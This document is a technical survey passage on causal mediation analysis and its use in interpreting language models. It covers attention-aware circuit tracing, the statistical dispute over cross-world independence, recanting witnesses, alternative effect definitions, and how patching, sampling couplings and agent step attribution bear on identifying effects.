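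*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) therefore recomputes the softmax. Its version, ACC++, treats each combination of a component and a direction as a candidate signal. It removes the most important signals one by one until the attention weight drops below a threshold, then repeats the process on the earlier heads it finds. On the indirect-object task, ACC++ reduced the average graph from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

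ACC++ needs no corrupted prompt, because it compares each signal with its absence. It holds the rest of the head's input at its recorded value, so components in between cannot change in response. Each step measures a controlled direct effect of a group of signals on one attention weight. It doesn't measure how much that weight affects the answer. In separate ablations on the indirect-object task, Franco and colleagues found that removing the signals often affected performance.

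On the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-2 2B answers "Austin". The ACC++ trace shows that the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to "Dallas". The head then moves information about Austin from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. An attribution graph with frozen attention would omit the signal's effect on where the head attends. But ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, which transcoder features are meant to explain.

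The method also shows that one head can attend for different reasons on similar prompts. In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 receives very different signals depending on which of the two names comes first. When the indirect object comes second, several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 uses that mark to find it. When the indirect object comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Graphs that treat the attention pattern as given would show 9.9 copying a name in both cases.

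### Later graphs and a test with attention running

Researchers have since used the frozen construction for other models and questions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that the direct effects are exact but exclude the features' effects on attention patterns. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same construction for models that process images and text. The causal checks in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) freeze attention and run in the replacement model, so they are even less independent of the graph than constrained patching in the original model.

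Better transcoders reduce the error terms, but attention stays frozen. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tests a transcoder that dynamically allocates its active features across layers. With the same budget of 360 active features per token, it scores 0.04 higher than Per-Layer TopK on the *replacement score*, which measures how much of the graph's influence passes through features instead of error terms. A graph with a perfect score could still miss the reason for an answer, as in the "Aunt Sally" example. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) classes this score as a measure of reconstruction and separately tests whether the whole replacement model makes the same predictions as the original.

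Two projects deal with attention directly. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University adds sparse attention features to the graph as nodes, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Draye, Lei and colleagues (*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, 2025) instead trained GPT-2 further until only 0.22% of its connections between positions remained active, with almost no loss of accuracy in predicting text. This makes it easier to identify the heads behind each edge, but the explanation then applies to the altered model.

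The choice of outcome matters as much for a graph as it does for patching. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) replaces the usual outcome, the next token's logit, with the score of a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 without ever changing the next token. Ablating features that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but lowered the toxicity score by just 0.7. The effects were less separate for truthfulness, where ablating the probe's own features changed the token in 25% of cases.

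The most useful test outside the frozen setting comes from image generation. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built graphs for the text-to-image model FLUX.1[schnell] with attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen. But when they changed a feature to test a graph, they replaced only the MLP that contained it with a transcoder and let everything else recompute, including 38 later blocks that the graphs did not cover. In ten of the experiments, annotators judged the images without knowing which ones came from an altered run.

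One experiment tried to correct the model's tendency to give an object its usual color regardless of the prompt. With the same number of interventions, features chosen from the graph corrected the color more often than the target feature alone. They also destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time as the target. A graph with frozen attention can therefore help find interventions that work when attention is free to change. But Mazur and colleagues judged the effects on the final image, so these experiments do not test whether the size of an edge predicts the size of an effect.

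## The dispute over cross-world counterfactuals in mediation analysis

Activation patching combines values from two runs of a model, but nobody can do the same with a patient. Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome of a treated patient who takes only as much aspirin as he would have taken untreated. To observe it, a researcher would have to withhold the treatment, record the patient's aspirin intake, and then treat him as if the first trial had never happened. Statisticians have disagreed since the early 1990s about whether a study should report averages of such quantities, and on what assumptions.

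James Robins and Sander Greenland, who defined the pure and total effects in 1992, concluded that randomized experiments could not determine them without further assumptions. Pearl accepted this in 2001, but he added a condition under which data do determine the average effects, and he argued that the effects answer practical questions. For example, a manufacturer that wants to reformulate a drug so that it no longer causes headaches needs to know how well the drug would work if patients took only the aspirin they would have taken anyway. A controlled direct effect can't answer this, because it is defined with everyone taking the same dose of aspirin. Pearl also cites a legal question about a pure direct effect. An American appeals court said the central issue in a discrimination case was how the employer would have treated the same employee if the employee's race or sex had been different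 and everything else had been the same.

### Cross-world independence and the mediation formula

Pearl's condition concerns Y(a, m), the outcome under treatment a with the mediator set to m, and M(a'), the mediator's natural value under the other treatment. *Cross-world independence* is the assumption that these two are statistically independent for every m. Researchers can never observe both in the same person, because each requires a different treatment.

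The assumption leads to an estimate in three steps:

E[Y(a, M(a'))]
= Σₘ E[Y(a, m) | M(a') = m] · P(M(a') = m)
= Σₘ E[Y(a, m)] · P(M(a') = m)
= Σₘ E[Y | a, m] · P(m | a')

The first step sorts people by the mediator value they would have under a' and averages over the groups. It needs no special assumption, and *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) proves a version of it for every nested counterfactual. The middle step uses cross-world independence to drop the condition M(a') = m. The last step replaces counterfactual averages with observable ones, which requires that no unmeasured factor confounds the treatment or the mediator. The result is the *mediation formula*, which studies usually apply within groups of people who share measured background traits, such as age.

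Suppose 20% of untreated patients take aspirin, and treated patients recover in 80% of cases with aspirin and 50% without it. The formula gives 0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.56 for the average of Y(1, M(0)). If 40% of untreated patients recover, the pure direct effect is 0.56 − 0.40 = 0.16. The 80% is an average over patients in general, but the formula applies it to the patients who take aspirin even when untreated. If the drug and aspirin work unusually well together in those patients, the true average could be higher than 0.56.

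A study could often detect such a pattern. Habitual aspirin users also take aspirin when treated, so aspirin would look more effective among treated patients who chose it than among treated patients who received it by lottery. The dispute is about dependence that would not show up in such a comparison.

### Why no experiment can settle it

A researcher who randomizes only the treatment observes M(a) and Y(a) together. One who also assigns the mediator observes Y(a, m), and may be able to record M(a) just before overriding it. Because each unit receives only one treatment in either experiment, Y(1, m) and M(0) are never observed together, so no data can refute the assumption that they are independent.

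Randomization can't enforce cross-world independence either. Assigning aspirin by lottery guarantees that the assigned dose is unrelated to a patient's traits, but it doesn't change how his response to treatment relates to the dose he would have chosen without treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* therefore describes cross-world independence as stronger than the other assumptions behind the formula. One exception is a crossover trial, which gives each person both treatments in turn. But Andrews and Didelez (2020) explain in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* that everything would have to return to its original state between treatments, which is rarely possible.

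Three fair coins, U, V and W, show how much this can matter. Let

M(0) = U and M(1) = W
Y(0, m) = 0 and Y(1, m) = V xor m

where V xor m is 0 if V equals m and 1 if they differ. W is independent of the other two coins. Y(1, M(0)) is then V xor U. If V is independent of U, its mean is 1/2. If V = U, the two always match and the mean is 0.

| | V independent of U | V = U |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold treatment | M is a fair coin, Y is 0 | same |
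| Treat | M and Y are independent fair coins | same |
| Withhold treatment and set M | Y is 0 | same |
| Treat and set M | Y is a fair coin | same |
| Mean of Y(1, M(0)) | 1/2 | 0 |

In a treated person, the mediator is W and the outcome is V xor W. W is independent of V in both cases, so the outcome is a fair coin flip unrelated to the mediator. Recording the natural mediator before overriding it doesn't help, because it is always W in treated people, and U can be observed only in untreated people, whose outcome is always 0.

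The total effect is 1/2 in both cases. If V is independent of U, the pure direct effect is 1/2 and the total indirect effect is 0. If V = U, the pure direct effect is 0 and the total indirect effect is 1/2. The same data are therefore consistent with either none or all of the effect passing through the mediator. The mediation formula gives 1/2 for the mean of Y(1, M(0)) in both cases, which is wrong when V = U. The pure indirect effect is 0 in both cases, and experiments can establish this because an untreated person's outcome is 0 at every mediator value.

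Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, state the general principle that experiments cannot determine a quantity if two models give the same result for every experiment but different values for the quantity. Both sides of the dispute accept the mathematics but disagree about what else a researcher may assume.

### Two causal models behind one diagram

Pearl's answer relies on structural equations, M := f_M(A, ε_M) and Y := f_Y(A, M, ε_Y), with mutually independent background terms ε. M(a') then varies between people only because of ε_M, and Y(a, m) only because of ε_Y, so the two are independent whatever a and a' are. Anyone who draws arrows from A to M, A to Y and M to Y, and reads the diagram this way, has already assumed cross-world independence. Pearl thinks the assumption belongs in the structural model. In his view, people can judge independence between counterfactuals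 sensibly only in structural form, where they can ask whether some omitted factor influences both M and Y.

Robins had proposed a weaker model in 1986, usually abbreviated FFRCISTG. It uses the same diagrams but assumes independence only between quantities that belong to one treatment, such as Y(1, m) and M(1). Robins, Richardson and Shpitser explain in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2021) how an experiment could check this assumption. It would randomize both treatment and mediator, then compare people assigned the value m with people who have m naturally under the same treatment. A difference would reveal a common cause of M and Y.

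The coin example with V = U passes that test but violates Pearl's model, because the same coin affects both M and Y. Robins and colleagues conclude that calling a diagram the true causal graph is neither right nor wrong until someone specifies which kind of model the diagram represents.

Under the weaker model, the data determine only a range for the pure direct effect. Robins and Thomas Richardson published the limits of this range for binary variables in 2010. For the coins, the range runs from 0 to 1. The effect is 0 if V = U and 1 if V is always the opposite of U.

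Some defenders of Pearl's model have argued that no realistic process would satisfy the weaker model but not the stronger one. Robins and colleagues respond with a hypothetical study of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. Some villagers join a trial that assigns the drug at random, while others can buy it from local shops. Ivermectin can harm the eyes by provoking an immune response, so the trial provides a clinic, open only to participants, that treats this side effect.

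People also differ in how readily they accept medical care. Outside the trial (A = 0), this trait affects who takes ivermectin (M) but does not otherwise affect whether they have poor vision (Y). Inside the trial (A = 1), a lottery decides who gets ivermectin, but the trait affects who uses the clinic and therefore how well they see. M and Y are unconfounded in both groups, yet the trait links M(0) to Y(1, m), just as the shared coin does.

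The statistician Philip Dawid had raised a broader objection in 2000, in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals*. He rejected any conclusion that depends on how one person's outcomes under different treatments relate to each other, because no data could bear on that relationship. He preferred to compare the probabilities of outcomes under different decisions, without assuming that each person has a fixed outcome for every treatment. On this view, the two versions of the coin example are equivalent as hypotheses about treatment and mediator, because every decision leads to the same outcome probabilities in both. Robins and Richardson take a milder position, keeping counterfactuals but avoiding assumptions about them that no experiment could test.

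### Judging the assumption in practice

Andrews and Didelez take a middle position, accepting that cross-world independence is untestable but arguing that researchers can reason about whether it is plausible in a particular study. Their example is knee replacement surgery, with walking speed as the mediator and quality of life as the outcome. They imagine a gene that damages knee joints and also worsens surgical scars. Without surgery, the gene slows walking. After surgery, the joint is artificial, so the gene no longer affects walking, but the scarring lowers quality of life. A researcher who looked only for ordinary confounders would miss this violation of cross-world independence.

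They simulated this mechanism with 327,680 combinations of parameter values that they considered realistic. When the outcome was a yes-or-no variable, the mediation formula was wrong by at most about 0.04, but that error can be large relative to the effect. In one case the true pure direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. The bounds that don't assume cross-world independence were far wider than this error, running from −0.424 to 0.566. When the outcome was continuous, the formula's error reached about three standard deviations of the outcome's random variation. The errors were largest when surgery, walking speed and the gene interacted strongly.

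The simulation shows that a hidden link of this kind can do serious damage. It can't show how common such links are, and no study has found a gene with exactly these properties.

Other assumptions can replace cross-world independence. Robins and Greenland pointed out that the problem disappears if the treatment's direct effect on each person is the same at every mediator value. The pure direct effect then equals the controlled direct effect at any m, which an experiment can measure. The coin example violates this assumption, because the direct effect on a person is V xor m, which changes with m. The assumption is also demanding in medicine, since drugs often work differently in combination.

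### The recanting witness

Even Pearl's model leaves some effects undetermined. One example adds a variable L to the usual diagram, which has arrows from A to M, from A to Y and from M to Y. The new arrows run from A to L, from L to M and from L to Y. Steen and Vansteelandt illustrate this with a job-training trial in which A is an invitation to workshops, L is confidence in one's abilities, M is finding work and Y is depression. Confidence helps people find work and also improves their mood directly.

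Written out in full, the nested counterfactual is

Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a, L(a), M(a', L(a')))

The outcome Y depends on the person's confidence with the workshops, L(a), while finding work, M, depends on his confidence without them, L(a'). In 2005, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl called a variable like L a *recanting witness*, because it takes one value in its effect on M and another in its effect on Y, like a witness who changes his story. L(a) and L(a') share the background term ε_L, so they are generally dependent even when all the background terms are independent. Measuring L doesn't solve the problem, because we can observe only one of the two values for each person.

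For example, let L be a fair coin in both treatment groups, let M = L, and let Y be 1 if L and M are equal and 0 otherwise. If the treatment changes nobody's L, then Y(1, M(0)) is always 1 and the pure direct effect is 0. If the treatment flips everyone's L, then Y(1, M(0)) is always 0 and the pure direct effect is −1. L is a fair coin in both groups either way, so an experimenter who gives each person one treatment can't distinguish the two cases, even by also setting L or M.

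Miles stresses that a well-run randomized trial can't rule out a recanting witness, because the treatment itself creates one. Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by grouping the paths differently. Pearl's model can identify the effect along A → M → Y alone, which uses only the untreated value of L. It can also identify the combined effect of all paths that begin with A → L, which uses only the treated value. But neither is the whole effect through M, which includes A → L → M → Y and leaves out A → L → Y.

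Pearl noticed in 2001 that some path-specific effects are not identifiable in his model, but he left open which ones. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl later answered this with a graphical rule. An effect is not identifiable when a chosen path and an excluded path share their first steps from the treatment and then separate.

### Effects that avoid the assumption

Many statisticians have changed the estimand instead of defending the assumption. The simplest alternative is the controlled direct effect, which a trial can measure by randomizing both treatment and mediator, even when a recanting witness exists. It has no indirect counterpart. The effect of moving the mediator from one value to another while the treatment stays fixed can't fill that role because, as Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025) note in *Challenges in Statistics*, it can be nonzero even when the treatment doesn't affect the mediator.

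*Randomized interventional effects*, the counterpart of resample ablation, replace a person's own M(0) with a random draw from its distribution among people with similar background traits. Given those traits, the draw is independent of the person's Y(1, m) by construction. Robins described the underlying quantity in 2003, and a 2014 version by Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues made it popular.

Miles objects that these effects can be nonzero even when no individual has an indirect effect, as illustrated earlier with randomly matched prompts. Extra assumptions can rule this out, but he shows that most of them also make the total indirect effect identifiable, so these effects lose their advantage as a substitute for it.

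Interventional effects also do not always sum to the ordinary total effect, because replacing every mediator with a random draw can itself change the average outcome. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* proposes a different class of interventions to avoid both problems.

*Organic effects* are motivated by the difficulty of setting a mediator at all. A person can reach a given body mass index in many ways, and each may affect health differently. Lok (2015), in *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects*, therefore considers an additional intervention on treated people that meets two conditions. It gives the mediator the distribution it has without treatment, and it leaves treated people's outcomes at each mediator value unchanged. Both conditions apply among people with the same pre-treatment common causes of mediator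 and outcome.

For a drug that lowers blood pressure, the additional measure could be salt. The right amounts would return treated patients' blood pressure to its untreated distribution, and salt probably affects heart attacks only through blood pressure. The direct effect compares patients who get the drug and salt with patients who get neither, and the indirect effect compares the drug alone with the drug and salt. The two sum to the total effect. A trial with three groups could also test the conditions, whereas cross-world independence can't be tested. However, the approach no longer requires each patient's blood pressure to equal his own untreated value. The second condition also usually fails when there is a recanting witness.

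The *separable effects* approach splits the treatment into components instead of intervening on the mediator. Robins and Richardson developed it after noticing that Pearl's examples describe a change in the treatment, such as altering a drug so that it no longer causes headaches. In their example, the treatment is smoking, the mediator is high blood pressure and the outcome is a heart attack. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other components of cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. Y(1, M(0)) is then the outcome for a person who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes, a treatment that someone could receive.

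If nothing confounds blood pressure and heart attacks, the mediation formula predicts the effect of nicotine-free cigarettes from a trial that compares ordinary smokers with people who quit. A later trial of the new cigarettes could prove the prediction wrong. The formula can't make this prediction if nicotine and the other components both affect some variable L that influences blood pressure and heart attacks (the recanting witness problem), but a trial of the new cigarettes could still measure the effect directly.

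The coin example shows how these effects differ. For the separable effect, suppose the treatment has one part that acts only on the mediator and another that affects the outcome without changing the mediator.

| Direct effect | V independent of U | V = U |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | 1/2 | 0 |
| Controlled, at m = 0 or m = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Randomized interventional | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Organic | 1/2 | 1/2 |
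| Separable | 1/2 | 0 |

Experiments on treatment and mediator can determine the controlled, interventional and organic effects because these don't depend on how V relates to U. The separable effect depends on that relationship, but a new trial can measure it by giving people only the part of the treatment that acts directly. Their mediator is then U and their outcome is V xor U, so we can tell from the average outcome which case is true.

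This is the only substitute in the table that recovers the original quantity, but it requires a treatment that really has two such parts. In *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, Nabi and Benkeser (2026) think this requirement may be reasonable for vaccines, where some ingredients produce immunity and others cause side effects, but harder to defend for many other treatments.

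### A marker for the untreated mediator

Nabi and Benkeser keep the original estimand and ask what would have to be true for it to refer to only one world at a time. They propose a *susceptibility marker*, S, a trait that exists before treatment and shows what the mediator would be without treatment. One of their examples is a vaccine trial in which M is infection and Y is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that can follow either infection or vaccination. S is 1 for people whose exposure and susceptibility would lead to infection without vaccination.

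They assume that people with S = 0 never become infected, vaccinated or not, and that people with S = 1 always do if unvaccinated. S then equals M(0), and

E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[Y(1, 1) | S = 1] · P(S = 1) + E[Y(1, 0) | S = 0] · P(S = 0)

Each average on the right concerns vaccinated people, with infection set to present or absent. The pure direct effect becomes a weighted average of the controlled direct effects in the two groups. Suppose 10% of people have S = 1, and vaccination lowers their risk of myocarditis by 20 cases per 100,000 when infection is present whether or not they are vaccinated. In the other 90%, vaccination raises the risk by 3 per 100,000. The pure direct effect is 0.1 · (−20) + 0.9 · 3 = 0.7 additional cases per 100,000, which combines a benefit in one group with a harm in the other.

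The formulation is less general because its conditions imply that the vaccine can prevent infections but never cause one, and that a single trait perfectly predicts who would be infected without the vaccine. Nabi and Benkeser don't claim this is plausible in most settings. If researchers could observe S, they could test parts of the assumption, since an infection in someone with S = 0 would refute it. If they can't, the formula helps explain what the pure direct effect means but doesn't make it measurable.

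The coins violate these conditions because treatment can switch the mediator on when U is 0. But the formula requires only a trait equal to M(0), so a researcher who could see U in advance could treat everyone, set each person's mediator to that person's U, and find out whether the outcomes average 1/2 or 0.

Some applied work still makes the original assumption of cross-world independence. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026) relies on it and acknowledges that it is untestable. Other researchers make the assumption without acknowledging it. Sarvet, Stensrud and Wen (2023), in *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference*, note that the mediation formula can equal the pure, separable, interventional and organic direct effects all at once if Pearl's model and some further conditions hold. Outside that model, the four effects can differ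 substantially. When Sarvet and colleagues reviewed applied studies of interventional effects, they found extensive evidence of what they call *identity slippage*, in which researchers estimate one effect and interpret the result as another. If researchers estimate an interventional effect to avoid the cross-world assumption, but then report how much of a drug's benefit passes through patients' adherence to their prescriptions, their conclusion still relies on that assumption.

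## Which of these effects can be identified when the whole network can be run

To observe Y(a, M(a')) for one patient, a researcher would have to give that patient both treatments from the same starting state, which Robins and colleagues note is rarely possible. In a language model, an ordinary patching experiment makes this observation, so most of the statistical dispute doesn't apply. Parts of it still apply when the model samples its text at random, when the analyst can't access the activations, and when the mediator is a concept such as refusal.

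### Why no independence assumption is needed

The argument has four steps:

1. *The analyst has the equations.* Correa and colleagues remark that a full causal model is out of reach for most real systems, so their methods rely on a diagram and data. A network's causal model is its code and weights.
2. *The analyst can see the background terms.* In a study of people, hidden traits make M(a') and Y(a, m) vary from one person to the next. McGrath and colleagues assign this role to the input text, which an analyst can read and supply again.
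3. *The analyst can run the same prompt twice.* A run leaves the weights unchanged, so the next run starts from the same state.
4. *Each prompt pair therefore has a known value of Y(a, M(a')).* The average effect is just the mean of these values.

Correa and colleagues define the probability of a counterfactual event as the total probability of all the units for which it is true. Identification theory is necessary when nobody can check the units one by one, but with a network, an analyst can sample prompts, run each one under both conditions and count those for which the event is true.

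In the three-coin example from the statistical dispute, now with prompts in place of people, the analyst runs the corrupted version of a prompt and records the mediator's value, U. The analyst then runs the clean version with the mediator set to U and gets the output V xor U. Over many prompts, the average output is about 1/2 if U and V are independent coins and exactly 0 if they are the same coin. Experiments that give each person only one treatment can't distinguish these cases.

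Cross-world independence can even be false without doing any harm. Take two equally common prompt pairs:

| Prompt pair | M(a') | Y(a, m) | Y(a, M(a')) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 + 4m | 5 |
| Second | 3 | 1 + 2m | 7 |

The true average is 6. The mediation formula ignores which mediator value goes with which prompt. It averages Y(a, m) over both pairs, which gives 4 at m = 1 and 10 at m = 3, and then averages those results to get 7. Patching gives 6 because it keeps each prompt with its own mediator value. In a network, an analyst can check whether cross-world independence holds and does not need to assume it.

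Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic, calling counterfactual claims about a particular prompt "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They use Pearl's ladder of causation, which ranks questions about association lowest, then intervention, then counterfactuals, and they put activation patching on the middle rung. Their claim seems too strong for a component of a deterministic network, because rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed shows what the model would have output. The code for the patch also specifies which variables stay fixed, which Joshi and colleagues say a counterfactual additionally requires. Their caution applies better to interventions that nobody has run and to variables that nobody knows how to set.

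### Sending different values down different edges

Full access also solves the problem of the recanting witness, a variable that affects the outcome both through the mediator and around it. In the network with M₁ = A, M₂ = A + 2M₁ and Y = M₁ + M₂, M₁ is a recanting witness for the mediator M₂. Putting the clean M₁ into the corrupted run raises Y by 3. This node-level patch can't separate the two routes, because M₂ and Y both receive the new value. If the equations were M₂ = A + M₁ and Y = 2M₁ + M₂, the same patch would also raise Y by 3, but the direct route from M₁ to Y would contribute 2 instead of 1.

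An edge intervention, such as path patching, changes what a component sends to one receiver but not what it sends to the others. In the original two-mediator network, sending the clean M₁ only to M₂ raises Y by 2, and sending it only to Y raises Y by 1. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to whole paths from the input embeddings to the logits in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, changing the messages that components pass along each path.

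Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that sets of paths can express strictly more than sets of nodes, which is true of a single run. Over several runs, an analyst could get the same numbers from node patches. The analyst would insert the clean M₁ into a corrupted run, record the resulting M₂, which is 2, and insert only that M₂ into a fresh corrupted run, giving Y = 0 + 2 = 2. Statisticians' main obstacle is therefore that they get only one run per person. Edge interventions save the analyst some steps.

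### Building the expanded graph

Separable effects require a treatment that really has two parts, such as nicotine (N) and the other components of cigarettes (O). Robins and colleagues draw an *expanded graph* in which the treatment sets both N and O, and each has its own arrows.

In a network, an analyst can build the two parts by making two copies of the prompt. Copy N feeds only the computation of the mediator, and copy O feeds everything else. With this setup, N can affect the output only through the mediator, and O can't affect the mediator. In an ordinary run the copies are identical, as the theory requires.

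Robins and colleagues imagine a future trial with four groups, one for each combination of N and O. For the toy network with M = 1 + A and Y = A + M + 3AM, the four groups are the four runs behind every pure and total effect:

| | O clean | O corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| N clean | 9 (clean run) | 2 (denoising) |
| N corrupted | 5 (noising) | 1 (corrupted run) |

They also prove when researchers can predict the results for the mixed groups from the two groups in which N and O match. With no hidden variables, this is possible if and only if no variable takes input directly from both N and O. A recanting witness that takes input directly from both violates this condition. In a network, researchers can fix this by computing the witness twice, once from each copy of the prompt, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do when they rewrite a network as a tree. They can't do the same with a person, because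 they can't give someone one level of confidence for job interviews and a separate one for mood.

Even this condition matters less for a network, because the analyst can observe the mixed groups instead of predicting them. For example, an attention head can take its query from one prompt and its values from another, and the analyst needs only one extra run to see the result.

### Does the residual stream make path effects unrecoverable?

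Vaidyanathan and colleagues write that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every mediator in a transformer, and that the effect along the target path then "cannot be recovered from standard interventional experiments". The first claim is right, because the earlier stream both feeds each component and bypasses it.

The second part holds for experiments that give each unit one treatment, but patching is a different kind of experiment. Denoising does recover the path-specific effect. The component receives the clean value of the earlier stream in the recorded run, and the corrupted value travels around the component in the next run. The patched output therefore reflects two values of the witness.

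Their warning about noising survives, but it concerns the choice of estimand, not whether an analyst can recover the path-specific effect.

### What one sampled reply would have said

Logits are the same on every run, but generated text usually varies because the software draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. These draws are background terms much like those in a medical study.

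Average effects are still easy to identify when the model samples its output. The sampler uses a new random number for each token, so if the mediator is the first token of a reply and the outcome is the second, M(a') and Y(a, m) depend on different draws. Cross-world independence therefore holds by design, and the mediation formula gives the exact average from the model's probabilities.

Suppose a model answers each customer message with two tokens, first "urgent" or "routine", then "escalate" or "close". It writes "urgent" with probability 0.6 on prompt a and 0.3 on prompt a'. On either prompt, it writes "escalate" with probability 0.8 after "urgent" and 0.2 after "routine". The chance of escalation is 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.56 on a and 0.3 · 0.8 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.38 on a'. The average effect of the prompt is 0.18, and all of it goes through the first token.

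A customer might instead ask about one reply. The model wrote "urgent, escalate" on prompt a, and the customer wants to know whether it would have escalated on prompt a'. The answer depends on the *coupling*, which is how we match the random draws of the actual run with those of the imagined one.

One natural coupling reuses the same random numbers. A sampler that lists "urgent" first picks it whenever the random number is below the probability of "urgent". Since the model wrote "urgent" on a, the number was below 0.6, and in half of such cases it is also below 0.3. In those cases the first token stays "urgent" and the model still escalates. Otherwise the first token becomes "routine", and the model escalates only if the other random number, which we know was below 0.8, is also below 0.2. This has probability 0.25. The total probability of escalating is 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.625.

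Some samplers instead list the most probable token first. On a', "routine" comes first and covers all numbers below 0.7, so any number that gave "urgent" on a now gives "routine". After "routine", "close" comes first and covers all numbers below 0.8, so the model closes the case. With this ordering, reusing the same random numbers gives a probability of 0.

| Coupling | First token stays "urgent" | If it changes, the model still escalates | Overall chance of escalation |
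|---|---|---|---|
| Same numbers, fixed token order | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Same numbers, most probable token first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate numbers for each context | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

All three produce the same distribution of replies for each prompt, so no number of ordinary runs could distinguish them.

Zhou and Sun (2026), in *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, study questions such as whether repairing a valve would have prevented a particular reactor shutdown. In an abstract example with the same probabilities, they prove that, given those probabilities and a complete record of the run, the answer can be anything from 0 to 0.625. Because the noise at each step is independent, they can bound each step separately and then combine the bounds. If the record leaves out a step, conditioning on the record can make the noise terms dependent,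 and then this method no longer works.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. If changing the prompt from a to a' can never turn "routine" into "urgent", and changing the first token from "urgent" to "routine" can never turn "close" into "escalate", the answer is exactly 0.625. Zhou and Sun also bound direct and indirect effects for a single run, though the extreme values of these effects need not occur in the same model.

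Someone with the sampler's code and the saved random numbers could replay the run and get a definite answer. But, as in the example, that answer can depend on the order of a list of tokens, which few people would count as a fact about the model. The average effect doesn't depend on that order. A claim about the effect on one reply should state either the coupling it assumes or the whole range of effects across possible couplings.

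### Pinning an agent's later actions

The same issue is more serious for agents, where each action changes the context for the next. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, asks what a company must record so that someone can later find out which step caused a decision. The method resamples one step's action from the agent's normal behavior and compares the outcome with the recorded run. Later steps can use fresh random draws, reuse the recorded draws, or stay *pinned* to the recorded actions.

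Mahale illustrates this with an invented four-step agent. Steps 0, 1 and 2 each choose 0 or 1 at random. Step 1 is a retrieval, and step 3 is a tool call that copies step 1's value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3, so steps 0 and 2 have no effect on it. In the recorded run, the actions were 0, 1, 1, 1 and the outcome was 1.

| Resampled step | Fresh draws afterward | Recorded draws afterward | Later actions pinned |
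|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no influence | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2, no influence | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh draws, the useless step 0 appears exactly as important as the retrieval, because rerunning step 0 also resamples the retrieval. Mahale proves that this equality holds on every run of the example. Reusing the recorded draws removes the problem.

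Pinning gives the pure direct effect relative to the recorded run, which is −0.25 for the retrieval. The remaining −0.25 passes through the tool call and is the total indirect effect of changing the retrieval. Direct and mediated contributions also differ within a single forward pass, because later heads, such as the backup name movers, change their output in response to a patch. Mahale is therefore mistaken in claiming that a single forward pass has no such distinction because no later component decides again.

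Even with reused draws, a total effect of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In the 10% of runs where the tool call reverses the retrieval, the outcome is always 0.5, whatever the retrieval returns. The retrieval's total effect in those runs is therefore zero, although its direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25.

Pinning can also create implausible runs. When the retrieval changes from 1 to 0 but the tool call stays pinned at 1, the agent would have produced that combination only 10% of the time. Mahale recommends reporting this probability separately for the runs in which the action changed, because the average over all runs is always one half, however reliable the tool call is.

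In real text, reusing random numbers becomes less effective as contexts diverge. Mahale compares it with *maximal coupling*, which makes two runs choose the same token as often as their probabilities allow. In a simulation with 32 tokens, where about 18% of the probability had moved between tokens, the runs agreed 82% of the time under maximal coupling. When they reused the same random number, they agreed 41% of the time with tokens in a fixed order and 8.6% with tokens sorted from most to least probable. With 100,000 tokens and a similar shift, agreement with a fixed order fell as low as 0.44%, while maximal coupling stayed at 82%. A fixed order isn't always better, since sorting by probability helped in some other simulations.

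Maximal coupling uses the token probabilities from both runs, which requires an extra forward pass per step. It is a good way to keep two runs comparable, but nothing in the model determines which coupling is correct.

These results come from invented agents and artificial samplers. Mahale preregistered an experiment on a live system to test whether one can identify the steps that matter from ordinary monitoring logs, but didn't run it because no suitable system was available.

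### Models behind an interface

Many people can only send text to a model, but they can still measure the total effect of changing a prompt. If the interface also lets them write the beginning of the reply, they can measure the effects that pass through that text. They can't identify effects that pass through internal components. For example, suppose two networks have input A, output Y and an internal component M that equals A, with Y = M in the first network and Y = A in the second. Both give the same output for every input, but the indirect effect through M is the whole effect in the first and zero in the second.

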